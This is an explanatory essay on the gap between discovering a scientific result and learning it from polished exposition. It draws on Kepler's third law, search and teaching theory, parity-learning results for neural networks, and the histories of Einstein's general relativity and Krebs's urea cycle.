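# The gap between discovering a result and learning it from polished exposition

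## What finding a result requires that learning it does not

The gap between discovery and learning is the difference in time, success rate, information or computation between finding a result and learning it once someone has found it. A pupil can learn in an afternoon a law of planetary motion that took an astronomer years to find, and a graduate student can work through in a term a theory that took several generations to develop. Interest in the gap has grown with artificial intelligence, because AI systems learn from enormous numbers of finished accounts and most of the tests they are given have known answers.

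According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, "discovery" in its narrowest sense means only the "eureka moment" of a new insight, and in its widest sense any successful piece of scientific work. The nineteenth-century philosopher William Whewell used a wide sense, in which a discovery consisted of a "happy thought", binding known facts together under the new idea, and verifying the result. Most later philosophers left out verification, and some kept only the happy thought. Whewell's sense is the useful one for comparing discovery with learning, because someone who reads a finished proof doesn't have to wait for the insight or do most of the checking.

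A known result is one that somebody has already found and written down, even if the person now working on it has not seen it. A child who proves Pythagoras's theorem unaided adds nothing to the world's knowledge but has still done a good part of a discoverer's work. An open problem is a stated question that nobody is known to have answered.

People mostly learn known results from polished exposition, such as textbook chapters and journal articles, which presents a result and its justification in order and leaves out the failed attempts. In *Is the scientific paper a fraud?*, the immunologist Peter Medawar (1964) argued that a paper with sound facts and interpretations might still be fraudulent in that it "misrepresents the processes of thought" behind the work. Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *The Last Human-Written Paper*, call the loss of that history a "Storytelling Tax". Researchers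 branch, backtrack and abandon hypotheses for months, then write up the work as a linear account, and other groups run into the same dead ends.

### A law that takes a minute to check

Johannes Kepler published his third law of planetary motion in 1619. In modern units, the square of a planet's period (the years it takes to orbit the Sun) equals the cube of its distance from the Sun, counting the Earth's distance as 1. Distance here means half the long axis of the planet's slightly oval orbit.

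Anyone with a calculator can try this on Mars. NASA's *Mars Fact Sheet* (Williams, 2007) lists its distance from the Sun as 1.524 times Earth's and its orbital period as 1.881 times Earth's.

- Distance cubed: 1.524 × 1.524 × 1.524 = 3.540
- Period squared: 1.881 × 1.881 = 3.538

The two figures agree to within 0.05%, and most of the difference is due to rounding. With more decimal places in both inputs, they become 3.5373 and 3.5375.

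A discoverer has five tasks that a learner does not: choosing the question, judging that an answer exists, forming the right concepts, searching for the answer, and checking it without a known solution to compare it with. To find his third law, Kepler had to pick two quantities, a planet's orbital period and its average distance from the sun, believe that some law related them, guess its form, and decide when the fit was good enough.

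Finding a result requires choosing a question. Williams's sheet has Mars-to-Earth ratios for twelve orbital quantities, which make 66 possible pairs, and nothing in the numbers shows which pair is worth asking about. The "sidereal" and "tropical" periods have the same ratio, 1.881, but the match is of no interest because they are two ways of timing the same circuit. Battleday and Gershman (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence for Science*, call this part of research the "hard problem". Their "easy problem", often very difficult in practice, is to optimise something that a scientist has already specified. One of their cases is AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts a protein's shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Biologists had wanted an account of the whole physical process by which a protein folds. Before the system did anything, its designers chose the narrower question of predicting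 only the final shape, because they saw that the answer would be valuable enough and that there was abundant data for it.

A good question may also have no answer of the kind hoped for. Mars turns on its axis in 24.6 hours and the Earth in 23.9. No simple law ties the length of a planet's day to its distance from the Sun, but nobody in 1618 could have known that, and an astronomer looking for such a law would not have known to stop. Someone who hears that a law exists, even without hearing what it is, no longer has to fear wasting a career looking for it.

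The concepts are easy to overlook because afterwards they seem to be part of the data. An observer on Earth can most readily time the interval between two occasions when Mars stands opposite the Sun in the sky, which is 779.94 days, or 2.135 years. The square of 2.135 is 4.56, far from the 3.54 that the law requires. The right period is 687 days, which an observer has to work out by allowing for the Earth's own motion. Distance from the Sun is also a natural quantity to record only for somebody who already thinks the planets orbit it.

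Battleday and Gershman make this point about programs that researchers had credited with rediscovering famous results. AI Feynman, a program that takes a table of measurements and returns a formula, recovers Newton's law of gravitation from columns that already contain the two masses, their positions and the gravitational constant. Newton had to propose that such a constant existed and that no other quantities mattered. STAHLp, a program from 1986, "discovers" the role of oxygen from two statements about mercury, one of which already includes oxygen as a substance that can combine with others. Before Lavoisier, most chemists in continental Europe did not think that air entered into chemical combinations. Chalmers, French and Hofstadter had made much the same complaint in *High-level perception, representation, and analogy* (1992) about BACON, another early discovery program, whose makers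 coded its representations by hand. Battleday and Gershman concluded that humans were the only intelligent system able to solve the hard problem. That conclusion was about the AI of 2024, and their analysis of what the programs' makers had supplied does not depend on it.

The search in this example is surprisingly small, although search is what people usually have in mind when they think about the difficulty of discovery. Suppose somebody has the twelve quantities and suspects that some power of one equals some power of another. If the powers are whole numbers up to four, each pair allows eleven different laws, so there are 726 candidates. Checking them at one minute each would take about twelve hours. Kepler's third law came ten years after his first two, though he had no such list to go through and had much other work to do.

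Finding a result also requires knowing when to stop. A reader who is sure of the law from the start and gets 3.540 and 3.538 blames the rounding. Kepler's own figures were rougher. Dividing the cube of the distance by the square of the period should give 1 for every planet, but the values available in 1618 give about 1.02 for Mercury and 0.99 for Saturn. Arithmetic on six planets could not settle whether the law was exact and the measurements imperfect, or the law was only approximate, so Kepler had to rely on judgement. Some other fields have what computer scientists would call a checker, a quick and reliable procedure for deciding whether a proposed answer is right, such as software that verifies every step of a formal proof.

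### What the learner still has to do

Learning a result still takes work. The reader who checks the figures for Mars in a minute already knows what a cube is and how decimals work, and the prerequisites for a modern theory can take years to learn. The discoverer needed an education too, so the fair comparison is between two people with the same background, only one of whom has the exposition.

Reciting a result also falls far short of understanding it. A pupil who has memorised "square equals cube" may try the formula on Phobos, the inner of Mars's two small moons, and find that the two sides differ by a factor of about three million. The square of the period in years equals the cube of the distance in Earth–Sun units only for things that orbit the Sun. For bodies that orbit another centre, the square is still proportional to the cube. A pupil who understands the law therefore compares Phobos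 with the outer moon, Deimos. Deimos is 2.501 times as far from Mars and takes 3.959 times as long to go round, so the cube of the distance ratio is 15.65 and the square of the period ratio is 15.67.

Exposition also leaves out details that the learner has to work out. Liu and colleagues checked 8,921 expert-written requirements for reproducing 23 machine-learning papers against the text of those papers, and found only 45.4% fully specified. Among the requirements for writing code, only 37.3% were. When they gave AI agents (AI systems that carry out a task over many steps) a fuller package with the code, the exact settings and the record of failures, the agents' success at reproducing results rose from 57.4% to 64.4%. The gain was real but modest, and because the package restored several things at once, it doesn't show how much the record of failures matters by itself. On tasks that asked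 the agents to go beyond the published work, that record sped them up but could also keep a capable agent from looking beyond the earlier researchers' approaches.

### Discovery and justification

Philosophers describe part of this difference with two terms that Reichenbach introduced in *Experience and Prediction* (1938), "context of discovery" and "context of justification". He illustrated the distinction by contrasting a thinker's way of finding a theorem with "his way of presenting it before a public". Reichenbach observed that real thinking is vague and jumpy and often skips whole groups of steps. He argued that the theory of knowledge should leave real thinking to psychologists and study a "rational reconstruction" of it, a chain of justifiable steps from the same starting point to the same conclusion. Medawar later complained that the published version misrepresents the thinking, but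 Reichenbach held that the reconstruction is in a certain sense a better way of thinking than the actual one.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers most often read the distinction as one between conceiving a theory and establishing how well the evidence supports it. These need not be successive stages. Many who adopted the distinction also treated conceiving a theory as a non-rational leap outside the scope of philosophy. Arabatzis, in *On the inextricability of the context of discovery*, quotes Reichenbach's remark that "The act of discovery escapes logical analysis", and argues against separating discovery from justification. The Kepler example supports Arabatzis's view. Someone working through candidate laws tests each one as it comes up, and a near miss suggests where to look next, so justification is part of the discovery.

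Reichenbach's distinction separates the question of how someone came to think of a result from the question of what supports it. The gap is instead the difference in effort between discovering a result and learning it. But the distinction does explain what polished exposition passes on, since the reader receives the justification and hardly any of the discovery. Someone can master the justification of a thousand theorems without having found one, and only evidence can settle whether such mastery goes with an ability to find new ones.

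### Four ways to measure the gap

The same question arises for machines. A language model is a program that has learned from a vast body of text to predict what comes next, which lets it answer questions and work through problems. Training is the process that adjusts the model's internal numbers until it does this well. The knowledge cutoff is the date at which the training data end, so the data cannot include a result first found later. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. In reinforcement learning, the model tries things and the training procedure adjusts it according to a score, which is roughly like finding something out for oneself. Distillation is roughly like being taught, because developers train one model on the worked outputs of another that already has the skill.

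There are four ways to measure the gap, for both people and machines, and the list of 726 candidate laws can be used to compare these measures.

Elapsed time is the most natural measure of the gap, but it depends on how many people search. One searcher needs up to twelve hours and the reader one minute, a ratio of about 700 to 1. If 726 searchers split the list, they would also finish in a minute, which would close the gap in elapsed time without making anyone better at discovery.

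The total amount of computation is the same however many people share it. Finding the result still takes 726 trials, compared with one for learning it. This count leaves out any work that does not consist of trials, such as coming up with the idea that periods and distances might be related.

Success rate is the share of attempts that succeed within some limit. A searcher who tries the candidates in random order has about an 8% chance of finding the right one within an hour, while the reader is nearly certain to have it, so the ratio is about 12 to 1. Within thirteen hours, both succeed every time. The number of permitted attempts matters just as much for language models, because it can determine which model looks better at finding answers. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) reviews work in which reinforcement learning made models more accurate on a single attempt, but the base models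 without that training matched or beat them when allowed many attempts.

Information is measured here by how much someone would have to tell the searcher. Singling out one candidate among 726 takes nine or ten yes-or-no answers, or 9.5 bits. A hint that one of the two quantities is the distance from the Sun leaves 121 candidates and cuts the work to a sixth. But the hint saves nothing for a searcher who would have started with distance anyway. How much time a given number of bits saves therefore depends on what the searcher would have done without them.

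The share of resources that goes to failed attempts can depend on how it is measured. Liu and colleagues analysed 24,008 runs in which AI agents attempted a set of AI research tasks. Failed runs accounted for 90.2% of the money spent but only 59.2% of the tokens, the small pieces of text that developers count to measure a model's work.

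## What theory says about the cost of finding and the cost of being told

Kepler's third law was one of 726 candidates, few enough for one person to check in a day. Most searches are much longer. For simplified problems, theorists have worked out how the effort of a search grows with the number of candidates and how much of that effort a teacher can save.

### A lock that clicks

A combination lock with ten dials, each with ten positions, has ten billion settings. A thief who tries one setting a second could take up to 317 years to open it. The owner can tell a friend the combination in ten digits, or about 33 bits.

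If the lock is faulty and each dial clicks when it reaches its right position, the thief can set the dials one at a time. Each dial takes at most ten tries, so the thief needs at most 100 in total. The example comes from Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), where each dial on the safe had a hundred settings and listening for clicks cut the average search from fifty billion billion settings to five hundred.

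The combination is 33 bits long in both cases, so its length can't explain why one thief needs two minutes and the other needs centuries. The difference is feedback on partial progress. The cost depends on it very steeply, as some in-between locks show. Suppose a click comes only when a whole group of neighbouring dials is right:

| Dials in each group | Most tries needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 × 10 = 100 |
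| 2 | 5 × 100 = 500 |
| 5 | 2 × 100,000 = 200,000 |
| 10 (the silent lock) | 10,000,000,000 |

The number of tries depends mainly on the longest stretch of dials the thief has to set without a click. An extra dial adds ten tries on the fully clicking lock but multiplies the tries by ten on the silent one. Repeated multiplication like this is exponential growth. Growth is polynomial when the number of steps rises only as a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square. Computer scientists treat the line between polynomial and exponential growth as a rough border between feasible and infeasible problems.

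Simon made a similar point about living cells. Copying a cell takes exactly as much information as producing the first one did, but evolution took an immense time to produce the first cell, while a bacterium divides within an hour.

### Teaching by examples

A teacher who knows the answer can simply state it, but teachers often work through examples instead. In *On the Complexity of Teaching*, Goldman and Kearns (1992) asked how few examples are enough. The learner knows a set of possible rules, one of which is correct. The teaching dimension of that set is the smallest number of labelled examples a teacher needs to rule out all the other rules when the correct rule is the hardest one to teach. Goldman and Kearns did not allow codes agreed in advance, such as "if I show you item 417, the answer is rule 417". The examples must lead any learner who considers only rules that fit them to the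 correct one.

Suppose exactly one of 1,000 items is marked. A teacher only needs to show the marked item, so the teaching dimension is 1. An unaided learner who can only ask whether a given item is marked may need 999 questions, because each "no" rules out only one item.

Now suppose the 1,000 items are in a row and every item from some point onwards is marked. A teacher needs two examples, the last unmarked item and the first marked one. The unaided learner asks about the middle item, discards half the row, and repeats. Ten questions are enough, since ten halvings cut 1,000 possibilities to one. The gap is now 5 to 1 instead of 999 to 1, though there are 1,000 possible answers in both cases. Zhu (2012) pointed out in *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners* that the learner does this well only by choosing the questions. With examples drawn at random, the error is inversely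 proportional to their number, so reducing it to one in a thousand takes on the order of a thousand examples.

The gap disappears if the problem with one marked item is changed so that there may be no marked item. To establish that nothing is marked, the teacher has to show all 1,000 items, as many as the learner would have to ask about. Goldman and Kearns proved that a teaching dimension can be no worse than this, and that when it is this bad, removing a single rule always reduces it to 1. The case bears on one of the discoverer's five tasks, judging that an answer exists, because examples save the learner no work when there is no answer to find. A general argument can save work, since one line proves that no even number above 2 is prime, while checking examples would never end.

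On this measure, teaching never requires more than finding, because the learner's own questions and their answers would have served as a lesson. The measure also understates what a textbook can do, since ordinary language is a code agreed in advance and a textbook can use it to identify the answer directly as "item 417".

### Finding a proof and checking one

A computer can check a formal proof in time that grows polynomially with the proof's length, by confirming that each line follows from earlier ones. But finding the proof by brute force means going through all strings of symbols up to that length, and the number of strings grows exponentially with the length.

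P is the class of problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Whether the two classes are the same is an open problem, known as P versus NP, and most complexity theorists expect them to differ. Deciding whether a statement has a formal proof of at most n symbols is among the hardest problems in NP, so if P equals NP, an algorithm can find such proofs in time polynomial in n.

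A proof that P and NP differ would show that every polynomial-time algorithm for finding proofs fails on some statements, but those might be rare or contrived ones that no mathematician would ask about. It would also concern how running time grows as proofs get longer without limit, so it would not settle how hard it is to find a proof of a particular theorem, which has a fixed length. A proof that P equals NP might not help anyone either, since an algorithm with a running time of n to the hundredth power is polynomial but too slow to use.

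Goldman and Kearns showed that finding the smallest set of examples that teaches a given rule is NP-hard, so someone who knows the answer may still have trouble working out how best to explain it. But always picking the example that rules out the most remaining candidates gives a set within a logarithmic factor of the smallest, and for several natural families of rules they gave fast methods that find the smallest set exactly. So a problem can be hard in the worst case but easy in most of the cases people care about.

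### Learning parity from steps and from answers

Theorists have proved that neural networks can learn some problems more easily when shown the steps than when shown only the answers. The problem they use most often is parity, which can be pictured as a row of switches, some of them secretly wired to a lamp. The lamp is on when an odd number of the wired switches are up. The learner sees many random settings of the switches, along with whether the lamp is on for each, and has to learn to predict the lamp's state.

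Parity is hard for the same reason as the silent lock. A learner who predicts from all but one of the wired switches is right exactly half the time, the same as guessing. Networks usually learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small adjustments to the network's internal numbers in the direction that most reduces its average error. With 64 switches, 32 of them wired, there are 1.8 × 10^18 possible wirings, and the part of each adjustment that depends on which wiring is correct is so tiny that small errors in the calculation hide it.

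Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, gave a network the intermediate results as well as the answer. These were the parity of two wired switches, then of the next two, then of all four, and so on up to the answer. They proved that a simple recurrent network, which reads its input one item at a time, can then learn the task in a polynomial number of updates. Without the intermediate results, its error stays near one half unless the number of updates is exponential. They also trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. With 32 switches, it learned nothing from answers alone in over two million training steps, but learned the task easily with the intermediate results.

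Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, proved that a one-layer transformer can learn parity in a single update if it is given the steps. The number of examples it needs grows slightly faster than the square of the number of switches. With 32 wired switches there are 31 written steps, which serve as the clicks. At each step the network has to pick one pair of earlier items out of a few thousand, whereas without the steps it would have to pick one wiring out of 1.8 × 10^18.

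In their experiment with 100,000 examples, a network trained on answers alone did no better than chance. Neither did one that got labels for every step but had to build each step on its own earlier steps, which were often wrong. Networks succeeded when the training procedure replaced their earlier steps with the correct ones, or when a filter held back later steps until the earlier ones were sound.

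The assumptions behind the negative results matter:

- The impossibility result for parity that Wies and colleagues use covers only full gradient descent, which averages over all the data at every update. It does not hold for the more usual stochastic version, which works from small samples.
- Kim and Suzuki's result assumes small errors in the gradient, in the least favourable direction. The number of updates it requires is exponential only when the number of examples is too. With polynomially many examples, the proven gap is much smaller.
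- Other methods solve parity easily. Gaussian elimination, the school method for simultaneous equations, needs only about as many examples as there are switches. A learner allowed to set the switches could flip them one at a time and watch the lamp.

Parity is hard for a particular way of learning, but Wies and colleagues also proved a result that covers every polynomial-time learner. If standard assumptions from cryptography or complexity theory hold, there are tasks that no such learner can learn from answers alone but that a simple network can learn when it is also given the steps.

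Later work has relaxed the conditions. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a much better learning guarantee with written steps than without for parity over all the switches; earlier positive results were for hidden subsets. The weaker guarantee doesn't prove that learning without steps must fail. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when worked solutions are rare, as they presumably are on the internet. They trained transformers to predict the next symbol on a mix of worked solutions and bare answers. This succeeded only when worked solutions made up more than about a third of the data. With 50 switches and worked solutions in a quarter of the data, the answers the network rated most probable were still at chance accuracy after some ten million examples.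 A short period of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers then raised accuracy to 100%.

After the first stage, the network writes out the steps a quarter of the time and is then always right. Otherwise it guesses and is right half the time. Each round of keeping only the correct answers doubles the odds of writing out the steps, raising the share from 25% to 40% and then to 57%. For a simplified model, Tsilivis and colleagues proved that this works in polynomial time as long as worked solutions are not exponentially rare. A modest amount of exposition can help a lot if the learner also has a score to practise against.

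### Exploring and imitating

Similar results exist for learning to act. *Deeply AggreVaTeD* (2017) compares exploration with imitation on a tree where the learner goes left or right at each fork and finds out its loss only at the end. A tree with 20 levels has 19 forks on each path and 524,288 end points. Regret is the learner's total extra loss compared with always taking the best path. Any learner that has to explore for itself has regret at least proportional to √(SN), where S is the number of positions in the tree and N is the number of attempts. With an expert who can state the exact loss that each turn will lead to, regret grows only with the logarithm of S, because one answer at the top fork rules out half the tree.

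This expert is unusually generous. If the expert's estimates are noisy, regret grows with the number of attempts, though it still depends only weakly on the size of the tree. For decision problems in general, the paper's comparison gives a polynomial gap and leaves open the possibility of an exponential one. An expert also helps less by showing less. *MobILE* (2021) studies learners who see the situations an expert passes through but not the actions that led from one to the next. Readers of polished exposition are often in the same position. Such a learner still has to explore, and the number of examples it needs can depend exponentially more strongly on the number of available actions than if it saw the expert's actions.

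A learner's prior knowledge matters as much as what the teacher shows. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, studied language models trained by reinforcement learning. If the starting model produces a good answer about once in a million draws, any method that relies on sampling from it needs roughly a million draws, up to a ceiling that depends on how strongly the training penalises drifting from the starting model. Far fewer answers can need scoring, because a well-designed method chooses which ones to submit. Foster and colleagues proved this for a simple mathematical family of models, and how closely it describes the training of full-sized models is an open question.

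### The evidence needed to single out a hypothesis

In 1919 Arthur Eddington's eclipse observations supported Einstein's general theory of relativity. Asked what he would have said if they hadn't, Einstein replied that he would have felt sorry for the Lord, because the theory was correct. In *Einstein's Arrogance* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that this was more reasonable than it sounds. Most of the evidence for a hypothesis is needed just to pick it out from all the possible ones, so someone who already has enough to do that needs little more to be nearly certain.

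A bit of evidence doubles the odds in favour of a hypothesis. Any one combination of the lock starts at odds of one to ten billion, so it takes 33 bits to bring it to even odds and ten more to bring it to a thousand to one. Reaching even odds therefore takes about three quarters of the evidence. A reader who hears the combination from someone trustworthy gets those 33 bits by being told and has only the last ten to collect.

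The argument holds only if evidence led the theorist to the hypothesis. If a thousand theorists each back a different guess, one of them may be right with very little evidence, and the other 999 may feel just as sure. The argument also leaves out the labour of working out the answer from the evidence. Kim and Suzuki's network had 100,000 examples of parity, when fewer than a hundred would normally have determined the answer, and it still did no better than chance. In research too, the decisive facts may be in the literature for years before anybody puts them together.

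### Real problems give hints

Research differs from opening a silent lock because real problems have structure and resemble older problems, and a half-right idea often gives half-right results. Simon described the search for a proof as highly selective trial and error, guided by signs of progress and by experience with similar problems. He also warned that his safe example may exaggerate the saving from clicks, because it treats all settings as equally likely. In his more cautious example, two watchmakers assemble watches of 1,000 parts, with a one-in-a-hundred chance of interruption at each part. One builds in stable units of ten parts. The other has to start the watch again after each interruption, and takes about four thousand times as long.

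Analogies and partial credit help in different ways. An analogy shortens the list of positions worth trying on each dial. If experience with similar locks narrows every dial to three positions, the silent lock has 59,049 settings left, and the thief can try them all in 17 hours, compared with 317 years for the full set. But if each shortlist has a 95% chance of including the right position, all ten include it only 60% of the time. In the other 40%, the thief tries every remaining setting without opening the lock and can't tell which shortlists were wrong.

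Easier versions of a problem can also substitute for feedback on intermediate steps. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, studied a network that has to follow a chain of links to its end and gets a reward only for naming the right end point. It never sees a worked solution, though it starts with a slight preference for moving forwards. They proved that a simplified transformer learns to follow the chain in polynomial time if enough of the training cases start near the end. If all of them start far away, it learns almost nothing even in exponential time. They then trained a small language model on arithmetic puzzles. It solved 52.9% of new puzzles at the hardest level when trained only on puzzles of that level, and 96.2% when trained on a mixture of easy and hard ones. Training only on very easy puzzles failed.

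The objection therefore shows that the size of the search space is not a reliable measure of how much work research takes. It is weaker against Foster and colleagues' bound, which already accounts for what the starting model has learned from earlier problems. It also does not explain where the hints come from. In the parity experiments, only someone who already knew the wiring could have written out the intermediate results. A discoverer has no such helper and must rely on signs of progress in the subject itself, which are much easier to find in some subjects than in others. Wies and colleagues said it was still unclear which tasks a network can learn from answers alone and which it has to learn in steps, and they did not know whether a few intermediate results would help as much as the full set.

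## What the historical record shows

Private papers sometimes show how a discoverer spent their time. Albert Einstein, Johannes Kepler and the biochemist Hans Krebs left enough notebooks, letters and first-hand accounts for historians to follow their work, in places almost day by day.

### Einstein and the equations he threw away

General relativity is Einstein's theory of gravity. Matter and energy curve space and time, and falling bodies follow the straightest paths available. Its central formulas, the field equations, give the curvature that a given arrangement of matter produces. Einstein began work on the theory in 1907 and presented the final equations on 25 November 1915.

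Few other physicists thought the question urgent. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly at any distance, which conflicted with Einstein's 1905 special theory of relativity. Norton explains in *Einstein for Everyone* that Henri Poincaré and Hermann Minkowski believed there were many easy ways to repair Newton's theory. Einstein noticed that in the repaired theories, a body moving sideways would fall slightly more slowly than one dropped straight down. The difference was too small to measure, but it bothered him. Observations gave little reason to seek a new theory either. Zahavy (2026) points out in *LLMs can't jump* that the only known anomaly was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an unseen planet.

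In 1907 Einstein realised that a person in free fall feels no weight. He also reasoned that if something pulled a closed box through empty space at a steadily increasing speed, a physicist inside would see every loose object fall in the same way, as under gravity. From this equivalence he worked out that gravity slows clocks and bends light, but it did not give him the general law of gravity.

Einstein published nothing more on gravity until 1911. According to *Einstein's 'Zürich Notebook' and his Journey to General Relativity* (Straumann, 2011), he was apparently working mainly on quantum physics, though he later recalled that from 1909 he had "pondered ceaselessly" on gravity. By the summer of 1912 he suspected that the answer involved curved geometry, but he didn't know the mathematics. His friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician in Zurich, found it in the library, in a 1901 article by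 Gregorio Ricci and Tullio Levi-Civita.

Norton goes page by page through a notebook of Einstein's calculations from the months that followed. Near the start, Einstein asks beginner's questions, such as whether a certain quantity stays the same when the coordinates change (it doesn't). Later he breaks off a long calculation with the remark "too involved". In October 1912 he wrote to the physicist Arnold Sommerfeld that he had never worked so hard in his life, and that the original theory of relativity was child's play by comparison.

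Einstein came very close to the right answer twice in these pages. The first time, Straumann explains, he wrote down the equations that the final theory gives for weak gravity. He then compared them with Newton's law, which any new theory has to match for a weak, steady field like the Sun's. Einstein was convinced that space would stay flat in such a field, but his equations implied that it would be slightly curved, so he gave them up. In fact the curvature hardly affects slow-moving bodies, so the equations do agree with Newton's law. He had even warned in an earlier paper that the assumption of flat space might be wrong.

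The second time, Einstein labelled an expression "probable gravitation tensor". It leads to the same equations that he published three years later, in the first of his four papers of November 1915. Historians disagree about why he dropped them. Janssen and Renn (2015), in *Arch and scaffold*, trace the decision to his use of coordinates, the numbers that label places and times. To recover Newton's law, he had to limit the choice of coordinates. Physicists now do this separately for each problem, much as a mapmaker chooses a projection. Einstein built the limit into the theory, where it excluded the viewpoint of a rotating observer, which he badly wanted to include. Norton holds the minority view that Einstein did regard the choice as free but mistakenly treated coordinate systems as real things.

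In mid-1913 Einstein and Grossmann published incorrect equations for gravity, in what historians call the *Entwurf* ("outline") theory. Einstein defended the theory for two years. He devised an argument that equations of the correct kind were impossible, and in November 1914 he published a long, self-contained exposition of the theory. A diligent reader could have learned the theory from it much as students now learn general relativity.

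Einstein had evidence against his 1913 theory for much of the time he held it. Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). Einstein and his friend Michele Besso calculated the figure from the 1913 theory and got 18 arcseconds, but Einstein kept the theory. A solar eclipse in August 1914 could have provided another test, because the theory predicted only half the bending of starlight that the final theory does. But the First World War broke out, and Russia interned the German astronomer who had travelled to the Crimea to observe the eclipse.

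The theory collapsed in the autumn of 1915. Einstein gave three reasons in a letter of 28 November, which is in the Collected Papers of Albert Einstein as *To Arnold Sommerfeld* (1915). The equations failed for a rotating system, they gave the wrong figure for Mercury, and his argument that no other equations would do was faulty. By then he had already published the replacement, in four papers on consecutive Thursdays:

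- On 4 November he brought back the equations from the notebook.
- On 11 November he extended them to all coordinate systems by supposing that all matter is electromagnetic.
- On 18 November he obtained the missing 43 arcseconds for Mercury.
- On 25 November he dropped the supposition about matter and added one term to the equations instead.

Einstein moved to Zurich in August 1912, 39 months before he reached the final equations. At least 30 of those months came after he had written down nearly correct ones. Of the discoverer's five tasks, checking without an answer key therefore took the most time in this period, while forming the concepts had taken most of the earlier years. His choice of question also caused him difficulty. Janssen's *'No Success Like Failure . . .'* describes how Einstein set out to make all motion relative, including acceleration and rotation, and accepted only around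 1920 that his theory did not do so. Some of the requirements he imposed on his equations came from this goal, which he could not reach.

How much time Einstein wasted between 1913 and 1915 is debatable. *About the Origins of the General Theory of Relativity*, by Trainer, quotes him telling a Glasgow audience in 1933 about "errors in thinking" that had caused him two years of hard work. Janssen and Renn see the wrong theory as a scaffold for the right one. While developing it, Einstein worked out the mathematics that connects field equations with the conservation of energy and momentum, and he could then get from the old equations to the new ones by changing only the definition of the gravitational field. He might have worked out the same mathematics sooner with the right equations, but this can't be tested.

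Einstein later wrote that, once general relativity had been worked out, "any intelligent student can grasp it without too much trouble". The one-term graduate course in the subject at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) counts for 12 units of 14 hours each, or about 168 hours of work. Its students arrive with several years of university physics, as Einstein did.

### Kepler's wrong rule and his right one

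Kepler was a 23-year-old schoolteacher in Graz when he began to ask why there were six planets and what determined their spacing and motion. According to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Johannes Kepler* (2008), he complained of losing almost the whole summer of 1595 to false starts. Then he had the idea that the five regular solids, such as the cube and the tetrahedron, fit exactly between the spheres of the planets. With one adjustment for Mercury, this matched Copernicus's distances to within 5%, except at Jupiter. The solids in fact have nothing to do with the planets, and there are eight planets, not six.

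In the same book, published in 1596, Kepler tried to connect the planets' distances from the Sun with their periods. For two neighbouring planets, his rule in effect made the ratio of the distances equal to the inner planet's period divided by the average of the two periods. For the Earth and Mars, that is 1 ÷ 1.44, or 0.694. The table compares his results with Copernicus's distances and with what the third law gives for modern periods.

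| Inner planet / outer planet | Copernicus's distances | Kepler's rule of 1596 | Third law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jupiter / Saturn | 0.572 | 0.574 | 0.545 |
| Mars / Jupiter | 0.290 | 0.274 | 0.293 |
| Earth / Mars | 0.658 | 0.694 | 0.656 |
| Venus / Earth | 0.719 | 0.762 | 0.723 |
| Mercury / Venus | 0.500 | 0.563 | 0.535 |

The third law fits four of the five pairs of planets better than Kepler's wrong rule does, so he could have found it in 1596 with the numbers he had. But he could hardly have shown that it was exact, because it misses Copernicus's figures by 7% for Mercury and Venus and by 5% for Jupiter and Saturn, where the wrong rule was almost perfect.

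Kepler needed better distances, and he got them from the observations of the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe, whom he joined in 1600. Brahe's group gave him Mars to work on. Kepler's best circular orbit still disagreed with the observations by eight arcminutes, about a quarter of the Moon's apparent width. Earlier astronomers, whose predictions were often wrong by several degrees, would not have noticed. Kepler trusted Brahe's accuracy and gave up the circle. After trying an egg-shaped orbit, he arrived at the ellipse. According to MacTutor, a history of mathematics archive, he finished this work in 1606 and published it in 1609.

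In 1619, Kepler described how he discovered his third law, in a chapter that INTERS publishes in translation as *Astronomy and Speculation into the Celestial Harmonies*. The idea came to him on 8 March 1618, but he made a mistake in the calculation and rejected the law as false. On 15 May he came back to it and found that it worked. It agreed so well with his seventeen years of work on Brahe's observations that he thought at first he was dreaming, or had assumed what he was trying to prove.

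The search for the formula was therefore short once Kepler had the right quantities and good values for them. He spent most of the time getting those and dealing with unrelated troubles. The authorities in Graz banished him for his religion in 1600, and between 1617 and 1620 he spent many months preparing his mother's defence against a charge of witchcraft.

Kepler never separated his third law from the rest of his scheme. In the chapter where he states it, he repeats that God took the number of the planets from the five Platonic solids. Haase argues in *Marginalien zum 3. Keplerschen Gesetz* that the law was a late insertion in a book whose real subject was musical harmony among the planets. Students today learn the law without the music or the solids. OpenStax's free textbook *Astronomy* covers all three of Kepler's laws in one section, which a student can work through in an evening.

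### Krebs and the urea cycle

Some discoveries go much faster. The historian Frederic Holmes's two-volume *Hans Krebs* (1991, 1993) reconstructs Krebs's early career from his laboratory notebooks and from conversations with him. In July 1931, in Freiburg, Krebs and a medical student, Kurt Henseleit, set out to learn how the liver turns poisonous ammonia into urea, which the body can excrete. They kept thin slices of rat liver alive in solution, added one substance after another, and measured how much urea the slices made.

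Most substances did little. In November they added ornithine, an amino acid, together with ammonia, and urea production rose sharply. Krebs had to consider whether the ornithine was simply supplying nitrogen. Further experiments showed that a small amount of ornithine could help produce far more urea than its own nitrogen could account for, so the liver had to be reusing it. By the spring of 1932 he had worked out that the liver converts ornithine in steps into another amino acid, arginine, and then splits arginine into urea and ornithine, which starts the next round.

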